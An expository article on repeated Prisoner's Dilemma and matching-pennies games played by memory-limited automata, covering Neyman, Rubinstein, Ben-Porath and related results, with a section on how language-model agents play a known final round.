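Neyman proved in 1985 that for every positive whole number *k*, if T is large enough and both caps lie between T^(1/*k*) and T^*k*, some equilibrium pays each player within 1/*k* of the cooperative payoff. With *k* = 10, both players get at least 2.9 per round in that equilibrium if the game is long enough. For a game of a thousand rounds, the caps could be anywhere from 2 to 10³⁰, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a thousand rounds is long enough.

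His 1998 paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, goes further. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equilibrium payoffs approach every point in the folk-theorem set, including the unequal bargains, if both caps grow without limit and the smaller one is subexponential in T. A cap is subexponential in T if its logarithm divided by T tends to zero as T grows. The larger cap can be as large as we like, as in the example with Row and Column.

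For two-player games in general, Neyman shows that the equilibrium payoffs converge to those of the endless game if the logarithm of the larger cap is negligible relative to both T and the smaller cap.

Cooperation disappears when the caps are exponential in T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an automaton with 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 states can have a separate state for every possible history of the opponent's moves. It can then carry out any strategy, so the cap has no effect and only constant defection remains. This takes 1,023 states for ten rounds and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

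| Caps in a Prisoner's Dilemma of T rounds | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both from 2 to T − 1 | Two grim triggers get 3 per round |
| Both from T^(1/*k*) to T^*k*, with T large enough | Some equilibrium pays each player within 1/*k* of 3 |
| Both growing, the smaller subexponential in T | All folk-theorem payoffs, in the limit |
| Both at least 2^T − 1 | Only 1 per round |

The second and third rows describe long games and don't show where cooperation stops being possible for a particular T. Their results also depend on a delicate protocol. Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that cooperation based on exhausting a machine's memory would collapse in the presence of noise. In the business-card construction, one misread move in step 4 is enough to start permanent defection. It is also hard to see how two players would settle on such a protocol without arranging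 it beforehand. The first row is less demanding, because players might well use grim trigger and tit-for-tat anyway.

### Other machines, other limits

Similar results hold for other kinds of machine. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) studies a game between a finite automaton and a perceptron, a very simple neural network. If the machines are limited enough and the game is long enough, the two can cooperate in almost every round. This holds even if the automaton can have more than T states, so here too limiting one player can be enough.

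*On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (Megiddo and Wigderson, 1986) studies players who use Turing machines with a limited number of internal states. A Turing machine also has an unlimited tape, so it can count to any number with only a handful of states, but those states must still determine where it stops. Only finitely many Turing machines have a given number of states, and against an opponent who always cooperates, each either never defects or first defects in one particular round. So for all but finitely many game lengths T, no machine of that size first defects in the last round, and two grim triggers are again an equilibrium.

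This argument fails if the machines receive T as an input. Mor and Rosenschein consider that case and limit time instead of states. Their game runs for a fixed number of clock ticks, and each comparison a player makes takes at least one tick. Grim trigger needs one comparison per tick, to check the opponent's last move. A player who also checks whether the game is about to end misses a move, and an opponent playing grim trigger responds as if to a defection. The player therefore loses more by checking the clock than it would gain from a well-timed defection.

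### When the prompt shows the round number

When a prompt states the total number of rounds and the current round, a language-model agent is given the count that ordinary automata must use states to keep. It resembles the automata Neyman mentions whose action can depend on the round number as well as on the state. With two states, such an automaton can play grim trigger for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. A cap on memory then no longer stops a player from exploiting an opponent known to play grim trigger in the last round. Even if the prompt omits the round number, an agent that sees the full history of a ten-round game can count the rounds.

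The counting argument does apply to an agent that has only a short history window and no counter. A 20-round window has about a trillion nominal states, but an agent with one still can't tell which round is the last in a hundred-round game where both players have always cooperated.

A counter is also not enough if the agent doesn't know T. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models exchanged messages and played 15 rounds, seeing the current round number but not the total. Their average cooperation rate stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15. The paper's first version compared this with the backward-induction prediction, but the second version withdrew the comparison because the players didn't know when the game would end.

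If agents know the last round and still cooperate earlier, limited memory is a poor explanation. An older explanation, from *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson (1982), is that players are uncertain about their opponent. A simple case shows how little uncertainty this takes. Suppose a player believes that the opponent uses grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. Defecting throughout earns T + 3 against grim trigger and T against always-defect. Cooperating until the opponent defects or the last round arrives, and defecting from then on, earns 3T + 1 against grim trigger and T − 1 against always-defect.

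The second plan is better on average if *p* is greater than 1/(2T − 1). In a ten-round game, a 5.3% chance of facing grim trigger is enough. A language-model agent rarely knows what model or instructions are behind its opponent, so it has good reason to be at least that uncertain.

### How language models play a known last round

Backward induction predicts that an agent that knows T will defect in the last round and in all the earlier ones, and experiments can test these two predictions separately. To defect in the last round, the agent only has to notice that no rounds follow, but defecting in all the earlier rounds requires it to expect the opponent to reason in the same way, many steps deep.

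*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports the cooperation rate in each round, shown below as a percentage, for models that knew they were playing ten rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
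| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 practically never cooperate in round 10, which fits the first prediction almost perfectly, but they cooperate about half the time in round 9, which doesn't fit the second. Claude Opus 4.6 fits neither prediction. It cooperates 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people, typically. The paper suggests that Claude may value cooperation in itself, but acknowledges that Claude may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these games.

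The first four models in the table played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, because these opponents never defect first. The paper likens the Gemini pattern to the reputation-building that Kreps and his coauthors described. That may be right, but a player that had correctly identified either of these two opponents would behave in much the same way. The experiment can't show whether two copies of Gemini 3 Pro would start defecting earlier and earlier against each other.

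The rates also combine results from several games. In one, players harvest from a shared resource, and everyone gets nothing if the total harvest is too large, so the selfish choice depends on how much the others take. A cooperative move in the last round is therefore not always a mistake.

In a game with more than two possible moves, an agent can reduce its cooperation gradually. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) had agents choose production quantities, where producing less keeps profits high for both. The paper's profit formula implies that the two earn the most together at 3.75 units each, while the one-shot Nash equilibrium is 5 units each. One agent raised its output slightly, to 4.5, in round 9. In the final round it produced 5.25, the most profitable reply to an opponent who produces 4.5.

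Smaller and older models may not respond to the last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4, so an individual always earns the most by contributing nothing. People contribute about half their tokens at first and gradually less after that, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size.

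Teo's models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. Yet when the prompt pointed out the final round, they didn't defect. Teo concludes that the models respond to the type of game they recognize and don't work backwards from its end. In automata terms, the round number was in the input, but the models' rule for choosing an action barely used it.

*FAIRGAME* (2025) found the opposite of what backward induction predicts. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which scores players by penalties, agents received lower penalties when they knew the number of rounds, particularly if at least one of the two was prompted to have a cooperative personality.

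Constant defection doesn't prove that a model is using backward induction either. GPT-5 Nano plays almost exactly as the theory predicts for a known last round, but a model that ignores the future would play the same way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that GPT-5 Nano hardly reacts to its opponent's moves. *SODE* reports that models trained to reason at length before answering tend to put too much weight on the immediate payoff. A short reminder to maximize the total payoff over all rounds increased conditional cooperation in several of them. A player who had worked backwards from the last round would already be maximizing that total, so the reminder should have made no difference.

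## What happens to cooperation when memory has a price?

Suppose each state of an automaton lowers its owner's payoff by 0.1 points per round. Grim trigger has two states, so two grim triggers playing each other earn 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 each. Neither machine ever enters its punishment state, so either player can delete it and gain 0.1 points per round without changing any moves. But that player's machine then always cooperates, and the other player can defect against it without being punished.

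| Row's machine | Column's machine | Row's payoff after costs | Column's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Always-cooperate | Grim trigger | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Always-cooperate | Always-defect | −0.1 | 3.9 |
| Always-defect | Always-defect | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each row is a possible pair of machines, not a stage of play, because the players choose their machines only once. In each of the first three pairs, at least one player would gain by switching machines. Only the last pair is a Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1.9 points less than the first. Two tit-for-tats are not an equilibrium because, there too, a player would gain by switching.

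In Rubinstein's 1986 paper, each state in a player's machine slightly lowers the player's payoff in every period, however rarely the machine uses it. To keep the model simple, he makes this reduction infinitesimal, so the number of states only breaks ties between machines with equal payoffs (a lexicographic preference). Grim trigger fails even then, because deleting the unused punishment state leaves the payoff the same and the tie-break favors the smaller machine. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay when nobody uses them regularly. In his model, a threat can last only if the states that carry it out are also used in normal play.

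### Three restrictions on equilibrium machines

*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) shows what equilibrium machines must look like when players value simplicity. Hernández and Solan present the argument in three steps.

First, both machines have the same number of states. A best response never needs more states than the opponent's machine has, so a player with a larger machine could always use fewer states and do just as well.

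Second, a machine doesn't return to an earlier state within a cycle. Suppose the cycle lasts ten rounds and Row's machine is in the same state in rounds 4 and 7. Column could then keep Row's machine repeating rounds 4 to 6 forever, or skip those rounds and repeat the other seven. In equilibrium neither change can raise Column's payoff, so Column's average payoff in rounds 4 to 6 must equal its average over the whole cycle. But then Column could get that average with a smaller machine that handles only those three rounds.

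The third step is that if one player takes the same action in two different rounds, the other must also take the same action in both. The unequal bargain in which Column always cooperates and Row defects in even rounds violates this condition. Column uses one state for odd rounds and another for even rounds, but doesn't need to count, because Row's moves already show whether a round is odd or even. Rubinstein calls this a "free" service that one player provides to the other. Column can therefore merge the two states into one that cooperates whatever Row does. But Column then no longer distinguishes scheduled defections from unscheduled ones, so Row can defect in every round, and the bargain collapses.

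In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this matching allows only two kinds of play. Either every round is mutual cooperation or mutual defection, or in every round exactly one player defects. The average payoffs then lie on one of two lines. The first runs from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The second would run from (0, 4) to (4, 0), but no player accepts less than the punishment level of 1, so only the part from (1, 3) to (3, 1) remains. (The two ends of that part drop out as well, because a player who earns just 1 can get it from always-defect with a single state.)

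Without a preference for simplicity, the equilibrium payoffs fill the whole quadrilateral of the folk theorem. Even the slightest preference for simplicity reduces this area to two lines, a change Rubinstein and Abreu call a "striking discontinuity". The lines cross at (2, 2), which the players can reach either by alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection or by taking turns exploiting each other.

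The point (3, 3) is still on the first line, so mutual cooperation can survive even though grim trigger can't. To sustain it, the players must use their punishment states at the start of the game. In Rubinstein and Abreu's construction, they begin with a long series of mutual defections, with a separate state for each round, and only then start the agreed cycle. Any later departure from the cycle sends the machine back to its first state, and the series begins again. Neither player can delete its punishment states, because it needs them to get through the opening.

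### The password machine

With an infinitesimal fee, this opening can be as long as the players like. With a larger fee, a long opening is expensive, and Muhammad and Joseph calculate how high the fee can go before cooperation becomes impossible. They use a machine they call a password machine, which has N states that defect, followed by one that cooperates. Each time the opponent defects, the machine moves forward one state, and after N defections in a row it reaches the cooperating state, where it stays as long as the opponent cooperates. Any other move by the opponent sends it back to the first state.

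Two copies defect together for N rounds and then cooperate forever. The opening rounds don't affect the long-run average, so each player earns 3, minus the penalty for N + 1 states.

With N = 1, the machine has two states. An opponent who saves a state by always cooperating never gives the password, so the machine defects in every round and the opponent earns 0. An opponent who always defects happens to give the password in the first round and earns 4 in the second, but that second defection sends the machine back to its first state. The opponent's payoffs therefore alternate between 1 and 4, averaging 2.5. If each state lowers the average payoff by λ, the password machine earns 3 − 2λ against a copy of itself, while an opponent who always defects earns 2.5 − λ. The password machine does at least as well if λ is no more than 1/2.

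The comparison is similar for longer passwords. A machine with at most N states can't defect exactly N times and then cooperate, because that takes a different state for each of the N + 1 rounds. It does best by always defecting, which scores 1 in N rounds and 4 in the next, an average of (N + 4)/(N + 1).

| Password length N | States | Average for always-defect | Highest price per state |
|---|---|---|---|
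| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.27 | 0.173 |

A longer password makes defection less profitable, but it also means paying for more states. The general formula for the highest price is

g(N) = [N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)],

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. With the standard payoffs this is (2N − 1)/(N(N + 1)), and its maximum is 1/2, at N = 1 and N = 2. If T were 5 instead of 4, a password of one round would fail at any positive price, since always-defect would average (1 + 5)/2 = 3 with one state fewer. The best passwords would then have two or three rounds, and the highest price would fall to 1/3.

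Muhammad and Joseph also prove that no other machine can support lasting cooperation at a higher price. The main reason is that a machine can no longer punish forever. To do so, it would need a group of defecting states that it never leaves while the opponent defects. But because each state has a price, the machine has to use all of its states, and it can use defecting states only in the opening, when the opponent is defecting too. If it entered such a group then, it would never leave, and cooperation would never begin. So any machine that supports lasting cooperation at a price eventually cooperates again with an opponent who always defects. A machine with *n* states does so at least once every *n* rounds, which guarantees always-defect an average payoff of at least 1 + 3/*n*. This leads to the same limit on the price as for the password machine.

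At a price of 1/2 per state, a player with the two-state machine spends a third of its earnings on states and keeps 2 points per round. Two players who always defect keep only 0.5 each. Cooperation therefore disappears while it would still leave both players much better off than mutual defection, because the highest price at which it survives depends on what a single player can gain by switching to always-defect.

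Other payoffs disappear at lower prices. Any positive price λ limits the size of equilibrium machines. With the standard payoffs, they can have at most 1 + 3/λ states, which is 31 when λ = 0.1. Only finitely many machines fit within this limit, so they can produce only a finite number of the infinitely many payoffs on the two lines.

### Why cooperation doesn't last if players can replace their machines

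Once two password machines have exchanged their password, they cooperate forever and no longer use their defecting states. If a player could change machines in round 2, always-cooperate would earn the same payoff with only one state. Both players would want to switch, and each could then exploit the other.

Rubinstein's semi-perfect equilibrium rules out such pairs because it requires that neither player would want to replace its machine at any point during the actual play. Under this condition, no pair of machines can sustain lasting cooperation at any positive price. Endless mutual cooperation requires only one state, so a player would replace any larger machine. Both machines would therefore have to be always-cooperate, but a player facing always-cooperate earns more by defecting.

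Alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection doesn't help. Every state must now belong to the repeating cycle, so the harshest punishment for a defection is to jump to another point in that cycle. Rubinstein shows that some defection is then always profitable. With the standard payoffs, a semi-perfect equilibrium either gives both players 1 or gives them payoffs strictly between (1, 3) and (3, 1), on the line produced by taking turns exploiting each other.

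The simplest of these equilibria uses two copies of a two-state machine. The machine always moves from its cooperating state to its defecting state, and moves back only after the opponent cooperates. If one copy starts in each state, the players take turns receiving 4 while the other receives 0, so each averages 2. If a player refuses to cooperate on its turn, its opponent keeps defecting. Each player uses the same defecting state to collect the 4 points and to punish, so the state is always in use and neither player can drop it.

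This arrangement also survives up to a price of 1/2. Above that, a player does better by switching to always-cooperate, which uses one fewer state. Always-cooperate receives 3 and 0 in turn, so its average is 1.5, half a point lower than under the arrangement.

With the standard payoffs, both kinds of agreement are possible up to a price of 1/2. Muhammad and Joseph prove that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium above a price of 2, and the only semi-perfect one above 1. They conjecture that the true limit is 1/2 in both cases. They checked all pairs of machines with up to two states, and some with three, for five sets of payoffs and found no counterexample, which is modest evidence that the conjecture holds for machines of any size.

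Whether the semi-perfect condition is reasonable depends on how players pay for states. Rubinstein's fee is recurring, so a player can save by dropping a state later. If the cost is instead a one-time expense, such as the cost of writing a program, dropping a state in round 2 saves nothing, so players have no reason to abandon the password machine even if they are free to change machines.

### Other ways to count complexity

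Measuring an automaton's complexity by its number of states ignores the work of monitoring the opponent. In *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, Banks and Sundaram (1990) also count the transitions between states. With this measure, players in equilibrium must play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means they always defect.

The two-state password machine has four arrows, but against a copy of itself it uses only two, the one from defecting to cooperating and the one that keeps it cooperating. The other two respond to moves that the copy never makes, so a player who also prefers fewer arrows removes them. The resulting machine defects once and then cooperates forever, whatever the opponent does. The password keeps the punishment state in use but not the arrows that monitor the opponent, and without those arrows an opponent can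 defect unpunished.

In *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts* (Eliaz, 2003), players can use any machine without penalty, but they prefer a simple forecast of what the opponent will do. A forecast counts as simpler if it has fewer moves between different states or fewer points at which the next state depends on the other player. Players replace a complicated forecast with a simpler one if the best reply to the simpler forecast does just as well against the actual opponent.

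Under this rule, patient players can keep cooperating with grim trigger. A player with any simpler forecast would expect an opponent that doesn't react, so it would defect and do badly against a real grim trigger. To keep cooperating, each player has to remember that the other would retaliate. The only equilibrium paths in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are constant cooperation and constant defection. Cooperation therefore depends on whether players save memory by simplifying their own threats or their forecast of the other player's threats.

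Whether cooperation survives also depends on how far ahead players look when they simplify their strategies. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, points out that Rubinstein's players simplify without considering whether this gives the other player a reason to defect. In Chen's alternative, lean equilibrium, a player simplifies only if the new pair of strategies is still a Nash equilibrium in payoffs. Two grim triggers form a lean equilibrium because a player that dropped its punishment state would have to always cooperate to keep its payoff, and the opponent could then profit by defecting.

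Chen's condition seems realistic for an owner who understands what the threat is for, but it is less plausible for a process that removes whatever hasn't been used recently.

### How randomness brings the other payoffs back

All the results about the two lines assume that each player's machine is known. Hernández and Solan allow mixed automata, in which a player picks its machine at random before the game, and let the price per state approach zero. They show that equilibrium payoffs can then come as close as we like to any feasible payoffs above the punishment levels, so they can again approach any point inside the quadrilateral.

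Their main example gives Row 7/6 and Column 19/6, a payoff pair on neither line. The players repeat a six-round cycle with one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation and three in which Column defects while Row cooperates. Row cooperates in five of the six rounds even though Column's move varies across those five, so Row would merge some states into ones that accept both of Column's moves.

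In the new construction, Row's machine does contain such states, but Column doesn't know where they are. The players go through three phases:

1. They defect together for k³ rounds, where k is a large number. This phase also serves as the punishment for any departure that a machine detects.
2. They follow a long fixed sequence of blocks of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which Hernández and Solan call babbling.
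3. They repeat the six-round cycle, mostly by reusing states from the second phase.

Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who first exchange threats, then make small talk and finally get down to business. The small talk provides many states in which to hide the few that the machine reuses. Row picks one of k/4 versions of the machine, each reusing different states. All versions play identically as long as Column keeps to the agreement, so Column can't find out which one it faces without taking a risk.

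If Column guesses wrong, the punishment phase starts again, and Column needs k³ states to get through it. Hernández and Solan prove that Column needs at least k³ states for each version it wants to exploit. Each version comes up with probability 4/k, and exploiting it gains Column at most 3 points per round, so those k³ states add at most 12/k points per round on average. The search isn't worthwhile if each state reduces Column's payoff by more than 12/k⁴ points per round.

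The price also has to be low enough that the players don't abandon the agreement for a tiny machine. With k = 1,000, each machine has about a billion states, and the proof works for prices between about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 4.2 × 10⁻¹¹ points per state. The price protects the agreement because, if the number of states mattered only for breaking ties, Column would use a machine of any size to gain a fraction of a point, and could search through every version.

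The argument needs both changes to the model. If players can't randomize, a small price leaves their payoffs on the two lines. If they can randomize but the number of states only breaks ties, some payoffs outside the lines become possible, but Hernández and Solan don't know which ones in general.

The paper calls its automata "outrageously large", since getting within 0.01 of a target payoff takes about a million states. The proof covers only two players, because with three or more, a machine may need a different punishment for each opponent and would have to use all of them during play. The players must also never misread a move, because a mistake could set off a punishment lasting k³ rounds. The theorem shows that the two lines depend on the players knowing each other's machines, but it would be hard to recognize this equilibrium in anything real agents do.

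Rubinstein and Abreu objected to mixing on the grounds that randomizing is itself complex, so players who like simplicity should avoid it. Hernández and Solan answer that the player who chooses the strategy may be different from the agent who carries it out. For example, an employer can think at length about how to train a salesperson, who then follows the training. The salesperson may also meet buyers from many firms with different training, which to the salesperson looks the same as facing an opponent who chose a machine at random.

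### What evolution selects

In the models so far, players choose their machines deliberately. In an evolutionary model, the machines in a population play against each other, and those with higher payoffs become more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if any small group of newcomers with a different strategy does worse and dies out.

Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, combined a modified version of this condition with lexicographic costs. They found that stable outcomes must maximize the players' combined payoff, which in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma means lasting mutual cooperation. This result is much more hopeful for cooperation than Rubinstein's, although players in both models prefer simpler automata.

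Cooperation can spread from an arbitrarily small group only if extra states don't lower a player's payoff. Suppose a small share ε of the population plays grim trigger and everyone else always defects. In the long run, grim trigger averages 1 against defectors and 3 against its own kind, so it earns 1 + 2ε before any deduction for states, while a defector earns 1 against everyone. If the number of states matters only when payoffs are tied, grim trigger does better however small its share is. If each state lowers the payoff by λ, grim trigger loses λ more than always-defect because it has one more state, so it does better only if ε is greater than λ/2. When λ is 0.1, grim trigger players must make up more than 5% of the population, and a smaller group dies out.

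Later work with real prices finds many more stable outcomes. As Muhammad and Joseph report, David Cooper (1996) subtracted a fixed cost per state from the average payoff and looked for neutrally stable strategies, against which small groups of newcomers may do equally well but never better. If the price is low enough, such strategies can come close to any payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Matthijs van Veelen and Julián García (2019) extended this to players who discount the future. They also showed that always-defect has a uniform invasion barrier, which means that newcomers of every kind must exceed the same minimum share of the population to invade. So a population can remain stuck in defection when memory has a real price, and evolution leads reliably to cooperation only when complexity just breaks ties between equal payoffs.

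### What could count as a state cost for an AI agent?

None of these works charges a language-model agent for its memory, so what follows is inference from the theory. The closest match to Rubinstein's fee is the cost of the text an agent rereads every round. If the prompt includes a rule for responding to defection, the developer pays for those tokens each round, even if the opponent never defects. The amount is tiny, but in Rubinstein's model even a tiny fee is enough to eliminate an unused rule, provided that someone tries to save the money.

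An agent could lose its punishment rule when a developer or an automatic tool shortens its prompt. Suppose the tool tests each shorter version against a cooperative partner and keeps it if the score doesn't fall. Removing the punishment rule would leave the score unchanged, so the tool would remove it, just as a player drops grim trigger's second state. An agent that summarizes its own notes to free up space could lose the rule in the same way after a few hundred peaceful rounds. Cooperation might not break down immediately, because the opponent would first have to discover that the threat was gone.

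Tests that include some defecting opponents would make the rule useful again, much as the password does in the opening rounds. Occasional mistakes during play could do the same, because they give the agent a reason to use its responses to defection. Before adopting the shorter prompt, one could also check how an opponent might exploit it, as Chen's lean equilibrium suggests.

Keeping a record of the opponent's moves raises the problem that Banks and Sundaram identified. The agent uses tokens to read the history every round, but a reliable partner's history contains almost no new information. If a developer removes the history to save money, the agent can no longer react to a defection, even if the punishment rule is still in the prompt.

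Other costs don't fit the model as well. Thinking for longer takes time and tokens, but an agent may do this only after something unexpected happens. A threat that costs money only when the agent carries it out is free while both sides cooperate, so the cost gives no reason to drop it. The same is largely true of instructions in a separate file that the agent opens only when it needs them. If a model learned to retaliate during training, the behavior is in its weights, and removing it wouldn't make the model cheaper to run.

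## How much more memory does a player need to exploit another?

In some games, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can protect itself only by being unpredictable. The standard example is matching pennies, in which Row and Column each choose heads or tails. Row wins a point from Column if the choices match and loses one to Column if they differ.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
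| **Row plays heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row plays tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Row can average 0 by tossing a fair coin, whatever Column does. This is the value of the one-shot game, the most Row can guarantee on average. If Column can predict Row's choice, Row gets −1.

Now suppose the players repeat the game forever through automata, and Row's automaton has the lower size cap. Each player can choose its automaton at random before the first round, but the automaton is deterministic. Row's long-run average payoff lies between −1 and 0, depending on how much larger Column's cap is.

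### A machine that beats every smaller one

If Row's machine has a single state, it plays heads forever or tails forever. Column can beat both with a two-state machine that starts with tails and switches permanently to heads if Row also plays tails. Column loses at most one round, which doesn't affect the long-run average.

Ben-Porath extends this to machines of any size. Column's machine starts with a guess about which machine Row has, and in each round it plays the move that beats the predicted one. A wrong prediction rules out the guess, so Column's machine switches to another candidate that would have made all of Row's moves so far. Row has finitely many machines with *n* states to choose from, so the wrong predictions must eventually stop, after which Column wins every round. Drawing a machine at random doesn't help Row, because Column's machine beats every machine Row could draw.

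If Row has *n* states, Column needs at most *n* times as many states as there are *n*-state machines to exploit Row. This limit is 128 states if Row has two, 17,496 if Row has three, and about 10²⁴ if Row has ten.

Column needs far fewer states if it guesses at random. In a proof Neyman gives, Column's machine consists of many blocks of *n* states, each containing a random guess at Row's next *n* moves. Column plays the winning reply to each guessed move and switches to the next block as soon as a guess is wrong.

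If Column guesses all *n* moves correctly, Row's machine must have returned to a state it was in earlier in the block, because it has only *n* states. Column guesses the round in which Row was previously in that state and jumps back to its own state from that round. If this guess is also right, both machines are in the same pair of states as in that round, so play repeats and Column wins every round from then on.

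Each block succeeds with probability at least 1/(*n* × 2^*n*), which is 1 in 10,240 if Row has ten states. With 51,200 blocks, or 512,000 states, Column finds a winning cycle with probability about 99.3%. The search can last millions of rounds, but those rounds don't affect the long-run average.

In general, let |A| be the number of actions available to the weaker player. If the stronger player's cap is at least c^*n* for some constant c greater than |A|, then as *n* grows, the weaker player's payoff falls to what it could guarantee with a predictable action. In matching pennies, |A| is 2, so a cap that grows like 2.1^*n* is enough to push Row's payoff towards −1.

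### Hiding in a random sequence

If Column's memory advantage is smaller, Row has a simple defense. Row tosses a fair coin *n* times before the game, then plays the resulting sequence over and over forever. Its machine needs one state per toss and ignores Column's moves.

Ben-Porath's proof that this works considers a single pass through the sequence. Column's machine starts the pass in one of its *m* states, and from any given state its moves are guesses at coin tosses, so it should win about half the rounds. The probability that it does much better by luck shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. The probability that it does much better from at least one of the *m* states is at most *m* times as large. If *m* is subexponential in *n*, this bound still tends to zero.

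Suppose Row has 1,000 states and Column has a million. The probability that Column wins more than 60% of the rounds in a pass from a given starting state is at most about 2 in a billion. The probability that it does so from at least one of its million states is still below 0.3%. Column would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) states to use the guessing method reliably.

| Column's cap, if Row's is *n* | Row's long-run average |
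|---|---|
| Subexponential in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰⁰ | Approaches 0 |
| At least e^(K*n*), with K above ln 2 | Approaches −1 |
| At least *n* times the number of *n*-state machines | Exactly −1 |

The first row is the main result of Ben-Porath's 1986 paper, published in a journal in 1993. It holds for every two-player zero-sum game, with the value of the one-shot game in place of 0. Neyman's survey leaves open what happens when Column's cap grows exponentially but more slowly than in the second row.

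Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada developed a more general method based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. They call the uncertainty that a randomly drawn strategy creates about a player's moves "strategic entropy". A key lemma limits how well anyone can predict a random sequence. For a series of coin tosses, the predictor's average information about each toss is at most the information it has at the start divided by the number of tosses. Bavly and Peretz (2019) use this lemma in their proof in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*.

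A machine with a million states can store about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per toss over 1,000 tosses. That lets it win at most about 58% of the rounds on average.

The defense depends on real randomness. If Column knows Row's sequence, or the rule that produced it, Column needs only *n* states to win every round. Row can do without randomness if its machine is sufficiently larger than Column's. Neyman proves that if *m* log *m* is negligible relative to *n*, some fixed sequence of *n* moves is too complicated for any *m*-state machine to exploit, even one designed to beat that sequence.

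The thresholds also depend on players randomizing only once, before the game. If Row's machine can randomize in every round, a single state is enough to protect it against an opponent of any size.

### Players who remember only recent rounds

A player with bounded recall can use a similar defense, even though it has no counter to keep its place in a sequence. It finds its place from its own last *n* moves, which works as long as no stretch of *n* moves occurs twice in the sequence. Such repeats are rare in a random sequence, so the sequence can be much longer than the player's memory. For example, in a million random coin tosses, the chance that any stretch of 50 tosses occurs twice is less than 1 in 2,000.

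In 1988, Ehud Lehrer proved a counterpart of Ben-Porath's theorem for players with bounded recall. If one player recalls the last *n* rounds and the other the last *m*, the first still secures the value of the one-shot game in the limit, provided (log *m*)/*n* tends to zero.

Suppose a player with 50-round recall repeats a sequence of a million moves against an opponent with 1,000-round recall. Each round has four possible outcomes, or two bits, so the opponent's memory holds at most 2,000 bits. That is only 0.002 bits per move of the sequence, so even with twenty times the recall, the opponent can win less than 53% of the rounds on average.

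If a game ends before a player's sequence of moves repeats, even an opponent who remembers every round can't learn to predict the next move. Neyman shows that a player who recalls *n* rounds can have this protection for a number of rounds exponential in *n*. With 50-round recall, a player can keep its moves as unpredictable as coin tosses for a million rounds, apart from the small chance that a run of moves repeats. Neyman conjectures that the protection fails completely in games longer than some larger exponential function of *n*.

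### Two players against a third

In Neyman's three-player example, two opponents can hold the third player to a lower payoff if they share a secret coin toss. The opponents have two actions each, so they can play four combinations. Against these four, the third player gets 0, 4, 8 and 8 points from one of its choices, and 8, 8, 4 and 0 from the other.

When the opponents toss separate coins, all four combinations are equally likely, and the third player averages 5 either way. If they instead use one secret coin toss to choose between the first and last combinations, the third player averages only 4.

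Automata can replace the coin with a random sequence that one opponent plays and the other records. Only the recording opponent needs much more memory than the third player. If the sequence has 200 random moves, each worth one bit, a third player with a million states can store about 20 of the 200 bits. The recording opponent needs at least 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶⁰, to store them all.

Bavly and Peretz ask how much memory the third player needs to prevent this. They use a three-player version of matching pennies in which the third player loses a point if all three choices match. It loses an average of 1/4 of a point per round if the other two players flip separate coins, and 1/2 if they share a secret coin.

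A player who remembers the whole game never loses more than 1/4 on average, because the opponents choose their strategies independently and their next moves remain independent given the full history. A player with limited recall forgets the rounds in which the opponents' moves became linked, so their moves look correlated to that player.

The third player's memory includes its own moves as well as everyone else's, so it can record information about older rounds by playing certain patterns, then use that information to predict its opponents. But the opponents see these patterns too, and could use them to coordinate even better. Much of Bavly and Peretz's proof consists of finding a strategy for the third player that avoids helping them in this way.

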